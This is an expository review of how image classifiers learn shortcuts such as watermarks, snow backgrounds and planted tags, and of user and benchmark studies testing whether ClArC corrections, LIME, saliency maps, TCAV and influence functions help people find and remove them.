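Dreyer and colleagues tested three kinds of network on four datasets and found that projecting out an artefact can severely reduce accuracy on clean pictures, even with the better-aligned covariance vectors. Projecting out collars from a VGG16 network that judged hair colour lowered its accuracy on pictures without collars from 93.7% to 56.6%. For an EfficientNet network that classified skin photographs, projecting out an artificial artefact lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 84.2% to 19.7%. In other cases, there was almost no loss. A VGG16 network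 that estimated age from X-rays of children's hands kept its accuracy of about 79% on clean pictures, and its accuracy on artificially brightened ones rose from 49.8% to 77.4%.

RR-ClArC had the best or joint best accuracy on pictures with the artefact for all twelve combinations of network and dataset. On the collar task, it kept the VGG16 network's accuracy at 93.6% on clean pictures and reached 92.6% on those with collars. It can also correct one class at a time. The team added a timestamp to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Correcting for it with either A-ClArC or P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising objects that resemble a timestamp, such as digital clocks. Applying the RR-ClArC penalty only to the tench score avoided this.

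A penalty doesn't solve the problem of overlap, though. If the later layers are linear and the penalty reaches zero, the score doesn't depend on **v**, or on any part of a useful cue that lies along it. RR-ClArC can keep some of this dependence by using a smaller λ, but then some of the shortcut may remain. The EfficientNet for skin photographs still lost 5.5 percentage points on clean pictures.

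Later work tries to limit the damage in two ways. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) applies the projection only under certain conditions, for example when attribution shows that the artefact was relevant to that prediction, so the model processes other images without the correction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts the CAVs. Concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in photographs of celebrities, tend to get similar directions, and the method adds a training penalty that pushes those directions towards right angles. Removing a shortcut then did less harm to the correlated concepts than with ordinary CAVs, although someone still has to know which other concepts need protecting.

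### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC against three other methods under much harder conditions, with few pictures and a shortcut that was almost always present. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is a small red square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the celebrity smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
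| Blond | Is the celebrity blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

For each of the first four datasets, they made two versions with 1,000 pictures, 800 for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). In the symmetric version, the shortcut pointed to the right label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the shortcut's two values, and the other had the usual value in 98% of its pictures. Each rare combination of label and shortcut therefore had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. Follicles was a real dataset of 1,507 pictures, and they kept its natural imbalance.

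The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on each version. Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. The network trained on symmetric Camelyon17 scored 99% on its validation images, but on a test set with groups of equal size it averaged 55.3%, with 9.2% for the worst group.

Besides the two ClArC methods, they applied three others to these networks:

- **Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO)** is the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on the bird photographs to reduce the loss of the worst group. In practice it trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those with a high loss. An adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n pictures, where C is a constant. A group of eight therefore gets seven times as large an addition as a group of 392.
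- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** assumes that the network has already learned the useful features and merely gives the shortcut too much weight. It retrains only the last layer, on a set with equally many pictures from each group.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** makes new training pictures. An image generator changes each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges the result. If the generator has only made the watermark bolder on an unsmiling face, the teacher still labels the face as unsmiling, and the picture joins the training data with that label. This fills the rare groups, and it requires no group labels.

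The table gives test accuracies in per cent. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones. The first number in each cell is the average of the four groups' accuracies, and the second is the accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
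| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
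| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

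CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine, and RR-ClArC on two. Delzer and Bender conclude that explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR. This is less clear for P-ClArC. It had a higher average than Group DRO on six of the nine, but for the worst group each method was ahead four times, and they tied once.

CFKD also had help that the others lacked, from a second network trained on a balanced version of the data. In the experiments, this network served as the teacher, a role meant to represent a human expert. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. When CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, the researchers couldn't work out why, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue looked right.

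The set-up put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare, so they reused 32 training pictures. The network usually classified these perfectly already, which left almost no error to learn from. DFR did much better on Follicles, where it had 372 pictures and the network still got some of them wrong.

### Group labels from SpRAy

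Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy instead of the true ones. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On these, the average and worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 5.0 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 86.8 / 75.2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 |
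| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 57.0 / 12.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

Most results were worse than with true labels. RR-ClArC lost about 11 points on both symmetric Smiling and Follicles, and on Follicles it scored below the uncorrected network. P-ClArC still improved the average every time, although on Camelyon17 it lowered the worst group's score.

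SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the shortcut is simple and visible. In symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 pictures that SpRAy grouped as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark belonged there. Every picture in this dataset had a watermark, and only its opacity varied, whereas the horse photographs either had a tag or did not. Gender, the shortcut in Blond, was harder still because a network can infer it from many small cues, such as hairstyle, make-up or a beard, which do not produce one consistent pattern of relevance. SpRAy gave no usable labels for either version of Blond.

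The tiny groups made this worse, because ten pictures (eight for training and two for validation) may have too little in common to form a cluster, and chance similarities among a few other pictures can stand out more. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out some pictures with a black bar across them instead of separating the two hospitals' colours. In Blond, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. The network may have used these cues, but the researchers had no labels to test this.

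Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. The best layer for computing relevance was a middle one for Squares and one of the deepest for the other datasets. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

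### Choosing a model with two pictures per group

Most of these methods have adjustable settings, such as the layer for the CAV or the strength of the penalty. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations of settings for the ClArC methods and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. With two pictures in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one more correct answer there raises the average over the four groups by 12.5 points.

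A poor model can easily score well on such a test. A model that classifies 40% of a rare group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both validation pictures right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. The more settings the researchers try, the more likely they are to choose a model that scored well by chance. This may be why Group DRO, which has few settings to tune, gave more consistent results than RR-ClArC.

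On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC's validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest with the projection after the sixth. This mismatch between validation and test accuracy also explains some odd results in the tables, such as P-ClArC scoring higher on Follicles with SpRAy's labels (78.3%) than with the true ones (76.6%). With the true labels, switching to a covariance-based CAV and changing nothing else would have given 81.1%, but a CAV from a linear classifier scored higher on the validation images.

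Wrong labels can do more harm in the validation set than in the training set. On symmetric Smiling with SpRAy's labels, one of RR-ClArC's 20 highest-ranked models did about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, so the noisy training labels had not prevented a good correction. But the mislabelled validation pictures led the researchers to choose a different model, which averaged 57.0%.

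## Wolves on snow: user studies in which explanations helped

Most of the correction methods above need somebody who already knows the shortcut. Researchers have run user studies to test whether explanations help people notice one. Two studies used the same example, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and the explanations helped in both.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, whereas LRP and integrated gradients also need access to the inside of the network. For a picture, it works like this:

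1. Divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of regions in each, and record the model's score for the class.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more the copy resembles the original.
4. Choose a small number of regions that predict the score well, and fit a linear model that estimates the score from which of them are visible.
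5. Show the viewer the regions that raise the score most.

The linear model g is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here z is an altered copy of the picture x, f(z) is the model's score for that copy, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible region and a 0 for each hidden one. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance.

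Suppose a picture has two regions, snow and an animal. The score for "wolf" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the snow, 0.2 with only the animal and 0.1 with neither. The linear model 0.1 + 0.7 × snow + 0.1 × animal fits all four scores exactly, so the snow counts seven times as much as the animal.

The fit is usually less exact. If the snow fills two regions and either one is enough for a score of 1, no linear model of this kind matches all four scores. With equal weights for the four copies, each snowy region gets ½. If a copy's weight halves with every hidden region, each gets only ⅓, because the fit now depends more on copies that still show some snow. A cue spread over several regions can therefore look less important than it is. Selecting regions cannot explain some models at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of one that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

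### Ten pictures, shown twice

For their experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right on eight pictures and wrong on a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.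 Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named snow only after seeing the explanations, which is too many to be due to chance. But the explanations may not have been the only cause. Every student looked at the same pictures twice, and no group took a second look without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow simply because they were asked again.

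A careful student could also work out the rule without explanations, because all the animals that the classifier called wolves were on snow and none of the others were. Twelve students named snow before seeing any explanation, although all the students suspected other patterns too at that stage. They were much more certain about snow afterwards. The explanations confirmed a suspicion for those 12 and seem to have revealed something new to most of the other 15.

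The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students never judged a sound classifier. Explanations that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same fall. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included a normal model for comparison. Its 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. With plain gradient maps, and with a less noisy kind called SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3.

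For all three kinds of map, most participants said the background-reliant model's map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Some of them recommended the model anyway.

### Deleting words from a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on text, where it hides words instead of regions. Their classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It scored 94.0% on test messages from the same source but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. The explanations showed that the classifier used words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word was in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

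The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to improve this classifier. Each worker saw ten messages, with the ten words LIME ranked highest in each, and marked the words to delete. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words and passed it on to new workers. Ten people took part in the first round, and by the end of the third there were 250 different classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose after workers had spent about 11 minutes per classifier and deleted about 200 words. The workers were not experts in machine learning and did not know about the web pages.

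Nobody had told these workers which words were shortcuts, so this is evidence that people can find and remove unfamiliar shortcuts using only attributions to words. In SHIFT, people later did much the same with features. But the workers in this experiment knew that their job was to find bad words. Also, no comparison group chose words from the messages without seeing explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LIME.

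The classifiers also improved more when a program picked messages whose explanations together covered many important words with little repetition. The program scores a word higher if it matters in many messages, then repeatedly adds the message that most increases the total score of the words covered. This works for text because a word such as "Posting" can be matched across messages. A region of one photograph has no counterpart in the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left choosing photographs to future work. They picked the pictures for the husky experiment themselves.

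### Predicting the model's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured people's understanding of a model's rule more directly, by testing whether they could predict the model's answers on new pictures, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this simulatability. The team recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed results from the 723 who passed attention and comprehension checks.

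Each participant worked on one of three tasks and had three rounds of training. In each round, they studied five pictures with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants saw an attribution map with each training picture, and others saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of what stands out to the eye in each picture, which don't depend on the model. Nobody saw maps during the tests, because a map can reveal the answer even to someone who has learned nothing about the model.

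After K training pictures, the score for a type of map is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy of participants trained with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of participants trained without explanations}}$$

where accuracy means agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. An overall utility score combines the three tests. On huskies and wolves, people trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted 82.5% of the answers on average, and people trained without explanations predicted 61.6%, which gives a utility of 1.34.

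One of the other two tasks used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape, and the other used ImageNet photographs of red foxes and kit foxes. Asterisks mark results that were significantly better than no explanation.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
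| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

All six attribution methods scored above 1 on huskies and wolves, but only three clearly did better than no explanation. The control map scored low, which suggests that the benefit came from information about the model rather than from just having a coloured map to look at. Each person saw only one kind of map, so a second look can't explain the result either. This makes the study stronger evidence than the original husky experiment, although the newer study did not include LIME.

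People could also do well at this test by using what they already knew about animals. To limit this, the team made sure that half of the model's answers were wrong on the husky and fox tasks, so that always naming the true animal would score 50%. Later work on text shows why a group without explanations is still necessary. *ConSim* (2025) automates the test by replacing the participant with a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model only the task and the names of the classes, and it matched more than 70% of the classifier's answers on several datasets. Always giving the true label would have scored 50%, so the language model must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any examples of them. Adding explanations changed its predictions only slightly.

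Researchers still score human participants this way, for example in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classification. Some have also used the test on explanations built from a network's internal concepts.

### Why the snow was easy to find

The maps did not help with the foxes, even though they were about as faithful to the model as on the other tasks and not noticeably more complex. Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness in a standard way, by removing the highlighted pixels and recording the drop in the score. They suggest that the cause is the limitation mentioned earlier, that a map marks a region without showing what matters in it. They also measured how alike the highlighted parts of the two classes looked in each task. The similarity was highest for the foxes, and the maps helped least where it was high. This could be a coincidence, since there were only three tasks,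 but it fits the husky result well. A highlighted patch of snow contains little except snow, so its location is enough to show what the model used.

The snow also covered a large area of the images. Grad-CAM and occlusion, which both produce coarse maps, did best on the huskies and wolves. The plain gradient was one of the two weakest methods there, but it had one of the two highest scores on the leaves, where the model seemed to rely on veins or edges. Colin and colleagues think a map works best when it is about as coarse as the cue. If so, someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't know beforehand which kind of map to use.

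The background mattered in every picture in both husky studies, whereas only a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a model can use a shortcut consistently without every explanation revealing it, so a map may not show the cue even when the picture contains it.

It took no special knowledge to see that relying on snow was a mistake, because a husky on snow is still a husky. Judging tissue samples takes expertise. Colin's participants did not even have to see the mistake. Anyone who learned that the classifier labelled white pictures "wolf" scored full marks, whether or not they thought it was a bad rule.

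Nobody had told the participants about the snow, so in that limited sense the experiment tests whether people can discover an unknown shortcut. But they knew that the model made mistakes, they saw many of them, and their only task was to work out its rule. The graduate students had also seen two mistakes before they saw any explanations. Somebody who checks a classifier with 95% accuracy has much less reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

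Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and found the evidence of benefits "most consistent" when people were looking for bugs or biases. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without explanations, 26 found some benefit, 33 had null results and 14 found some harm, and a study could count in more than one group.

That conclusion is based on eight publications. They include both husky studies and the one by Adebayo and colleagues, who themselves concluded that participants failed to identify defective models from the maps. Two others report interviews with AI developers. Müller also warns that developers may stop searching once they have found one apparent problem in a few examples. In one study, maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact but were less useful for establishing that it did not.

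None of these results shows how much the benefit of explanations depends on people being told what to look for. Measuring that requires giving the same explanations to people who have been warned about possible shortcuts and to people who have not, as *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) did with 200 participants.

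## Shortcuts nobody was told about: a blinded study of 200 people

Explanations revealed that a classifier was relying on the snow behind the wolves, but in other tests people struggled to use them to find a model's faults. Julius Adebayo, who also led the study of 54 quality testers, and three colleagues tried to explain these mixed results in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They suspected that explanations had mostly succeeded where somebody already knew or suspected the shortcut. They studied three kinds of post hoc explanation, which researchers compute for a finished model: attribution maps, concept scores and rankings of training pictures. They planted shortcuts in image classifiers, measured how the explanations changed, and asked 200 people to judge the classifiers with or without a warning.

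### Planted shortcuts and the spurious score

The team used three cues: a tag with the letters "MGH" (like a hospital's mark on a scan), a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background, which the team counts as non-visible.

In each of three tasks, the researchers added one cue to the training pictures of only one class. The first task was to sort 12,282 hand radiographs into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty, and the class with the cue was pre-puberty. The second was to sort 5,778 knee radiographs into five grades of arthritis, and the class with the cue was grade 2. The third was to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds.

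To check that a model really relied on the cue, the team defined a spurious score. Let x be a picture without the cue, x⁺ the same picture with the cue added, and j the class that had the cue in training. Then

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\text{model assigns } x^{+} \text{ to } j \;\big|\; \text{model does not assign } x \text{ to } j\big)$$

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 clean hand radiographs and puts 200 of them in the pre-puberty class. The score excludes those 200. If the researchers add the tag to the other 800 and the model now classifies 720 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 720/800 = 0.90. Lapuschkin and colleagues similarly pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a sports car, but this score measures the tag's effect across a whole set of pictures.

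The team called a model spurious ("defective" below) if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal ("sound" below) if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A sound model could still rely on a shortcut that nobody planted. A defective model has a severe fault, because adding the cue to a picture overrides almost everything else in it. Many real shortcuts are milder, so the defective models should have been relatively easy to catch.

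### Comparing the maps

The team drew maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled, and SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the picture:

$$M(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x F(x + n_i)$$

Each nᵢ is a fresh sample of random noise. The team used 50 copies, with a noise standard deviation of 15% of the range of pixel values. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation itself. At each hidden neuron, it passes back only positive values, and only if the neuron was active.

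The team then made four comparisons. The ideal map in two of them puts all the relevance on the cue.

| Measure | Maps from | Compared with | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Defective model, pictures with the cue | Ideal map | The maps reveal the cue |
| Cause for concern | Defective model, clean pictures | Sound model, clean pictures | The maps give no warning |
| False alarm | Sound model, pictures with the cue | Defective model, pictures with the cue | The maps make a sound model look defective |
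| False alarm, ideal | Sound model, pictures with the cue | Ideal map | The maps highlight a cue that the model ignores |

They measured how alike two maps look with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag, the averages were:

| Pictures | Method | Known shortcut | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal |
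|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
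| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The "known shortcut" values are moderate to high for hands and dogs, so the maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the model used it. For the blurred background, the values were only 0.13 to 0.35, so knowing about the blur would not have helped much.

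A highlighted tag is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maps also highlighted it in sound models. On the hand radiographs, integrated gradients showed a clear difference, with 0.67 for the defective model and 0.46 for the sound one. On the dog photographs the difference almost disappeared, and with plain gradients the sound model's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the defective model's (0.71). Guided backpropagation had the highest "known shortcut" values but also the worst problem with false alarms. This fits an earlier finding by Adebayo and colleagues that its maps hardly change when random numbers replace the weights in a network's later layers, which means the maps depend more on the picture than on what the model has learned about it.

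### Why clean pictures give no warning

A tag that is missing from a picture has no share of the output for an attribution map to show. Suppose a defective model's score for pre-puberty is

$$F = b + 10\,\max(0,\; t - 0.5)$$

where b is the evidence from the bones and t is the brightness of one corner, which is 0 without the tag and 1 with it. In a tagged picture the tag adds 5 to the score, and integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns exactly 5 to the corner. In a clean picture the score is just b. The gradient in the corner is 0, and so is the integrated-gradients value, because the corner is the same as the baseline. SmoothGrad's noise would almost never lift t past 0.5. A sound model whose score is simply b would produce the same map, so nobody could tell the two models apart.

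Real networks do not separate the tag from the bones so neatly. With three of the four methods, the "cause for concern" values for the tag were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak similarity on the team's own scale, so the two models' maps of clean pictures looked fairly different. The team still concludes that the maps give no sign of an unknown shortcut. The values alone don't establish this, because the team defines a high value as meaning no warning. A better reason is that a person inspecting a classifier usually has no sound copy to compare it with, and a different map need not look wrong. Two sound models trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, but the study gives no figure for that.

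The measure also treats an unknown shortcut as one that is missing from the pictures under inspection, but a shortcut can be visible in the pictures and still be unknown. Someone who looked through the training data would find the tag on the pre-puberty radiographs but might not realise that the model was using it. Only a test with people can show how often they would realise this.

The paper's practical advice is for confirming a suspected shortcut. To check whether a classifier relies on a visible cue, a person should draw relevance maps for images that contain the cue, explaining the score for the class associated with it. Both steps require an idea of what the cue is.

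### Concept scores and influential training pictures

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) uses the same kind of vector as the ClArC methods. It computes how quickly a class score changes as the activations move towards a concept, the same rate that RR-ClArC tries to bring to zero. TCAV combines this rate over many pictures into one score for each class and concept, so the viewer sees a bar chart with named concepts instead of a highlighted region.

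For the hand radiographs, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When the team added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the defective model relied on it. The scores did not show reliance on the blur, even when the team tested for it. With only the ordinary concepts, the team found no significant difference between the defective and sound models. A test on a handful of concepts could easily miss a small difference, but viewers would have no reason to suspect the tag anyway if the chart had no bar for it.

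The team tried ACE, a program that might avoid this problem because it finds concepts by itself. It cuts pictures into segments and groups similar segments into concepts. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-point ranking explains a prediction by listing the training pictures that affected it most. The team used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test picture x_t would change if a training picture x_i counted for slightly more:

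$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, θ is the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with a single weight, if the two gradients are 2 and 3 and H is 6, the influence is −(2 × 3)/6 = −1. The minus sign means that giving the training picture more weight would lower the loss on the test picture. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team computed them on a simpler linear model trained to imitate the network.

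When the model was defective and the test picture had a tag, more of the top-ranked training pictures had the tag too. Someone who knew about the tag could take this as confirmation of the defect, but it might falsely reassure anyone else. The tagged training pictures are all in the pre-puberty class, so a tagged pre-puberty radiograph brings up other pre-puberty radiographs, as one would expect from a good classifier. If the test picture has no tag, the viewer may not see the pattern at all.

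### What the participants decided

The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team randomly chose who was told about possible shortcuts and who was blinded. Participants saw the model's predictions with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or influential training pictures, and a control group saw only the predictions. Of the 200 people, 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 had "major familiarity" with the subject, and 99 had little or none.

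The table shows the median ratings. Asterisks mark statistically significant results, and the team used the control group as the standard of comparison.

| Explanation | Sound model, blinded | Sound model, told | Defective model, blinded | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training pictures | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
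| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The team concludes that none of the explanations helped blinded participants detect the shortcut. Yet the blinded control group gave both models a median rating of 4, while blinded users of SmoothGrad gave the sound model a 4 and the defective one a 3. TCAV produced the same medians as SmoothGrad. Among the explanations, only the influential training pictures led to equal ratings for the two models, which suggests that they made people a little warier of both.

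The team still counts this as a failure because participants had to make a decision, and a 3 is the middle of the scale. At least half of the blinded SmoothGrad users gave the defective model a 3 or more, so their ratings gave no clear reason to reject a classifier that depends on a planted cue. A lower rating also doesn't prove that the participant noticed the cue, since people can doubt a model for the wrong reason or for no particular reason.

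The table better supports a weaker claim, that SmoothGrad maps and TCAV scores made blinded people more hesitant about the defective model, but not enough to reject it. Even this claim needs some caution, because a median can move a whole point when very few people change their minds. If 49 out of 100 people answer 3 and the rest answer 4, the median is 4, but it drops to 3 if two more people answer 3. The control participants who had been told about shortcuts preferred the *defective* model by 4 to 3 although they had seen no explanations, so a one-point difference can arise without any insight into the shortcut.

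Among the participants who had been told about the shortcut, only those shown TCAV scores rejected the defective model, with a median rating of 2. The warning didn't change the other medians for that model, which stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad, 3 with influential training pictures and 4 with no explanation. The ratings therefore support the study's main contrast, between known and unknown shortcuts, for only one of the three methods, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the computed measures.

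TCAV may have done better because its scores are named, so someone who has heard that the model might use a tag can look for a bar labelled "tag". SmoothGrad was also at a disadvantage on dogs, where its maps highlighted the tag almost as much for sound models (0.73) as for defective ones (0.76). The paper does not report whether the photographs shown to participants contained the cue. If they did not, the maps could hardly have revealed it, even to someone who had been warned.

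A task can also let participants guess that there is a shortcut to find, as it did in the word-deletion experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which concepts in an image model were spurious, so they too could guess that some were.

### Two earlier studies

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, all 54 participants saw maps, and the photographs contained the cue. The team had given each breed its own background, with beagles in a canyon and pugs on a highway. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the model that relied on these backgrounds a median rating of 2, which counted as a rejection for TCAV in the later study.

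The researchers did not call this a success, because participants rejected other faulty models more firmly. With SmoothGrad, the background-reliant model averaged 1.98 and a model trained on random labels averaged 1.31. Training on random labels made the predictions visibly wrong, and participants mostly cited the predictions, not the maps, as their reason. But by the later study's standard, the SmoothGrad users of 2020 had also rejected the background-reliant model. The maps may not have caused that rejection. The study had no group without maps, and participants may have grown suspicious simply from seeing dogs pasted onto waterfalls and sand dunes.

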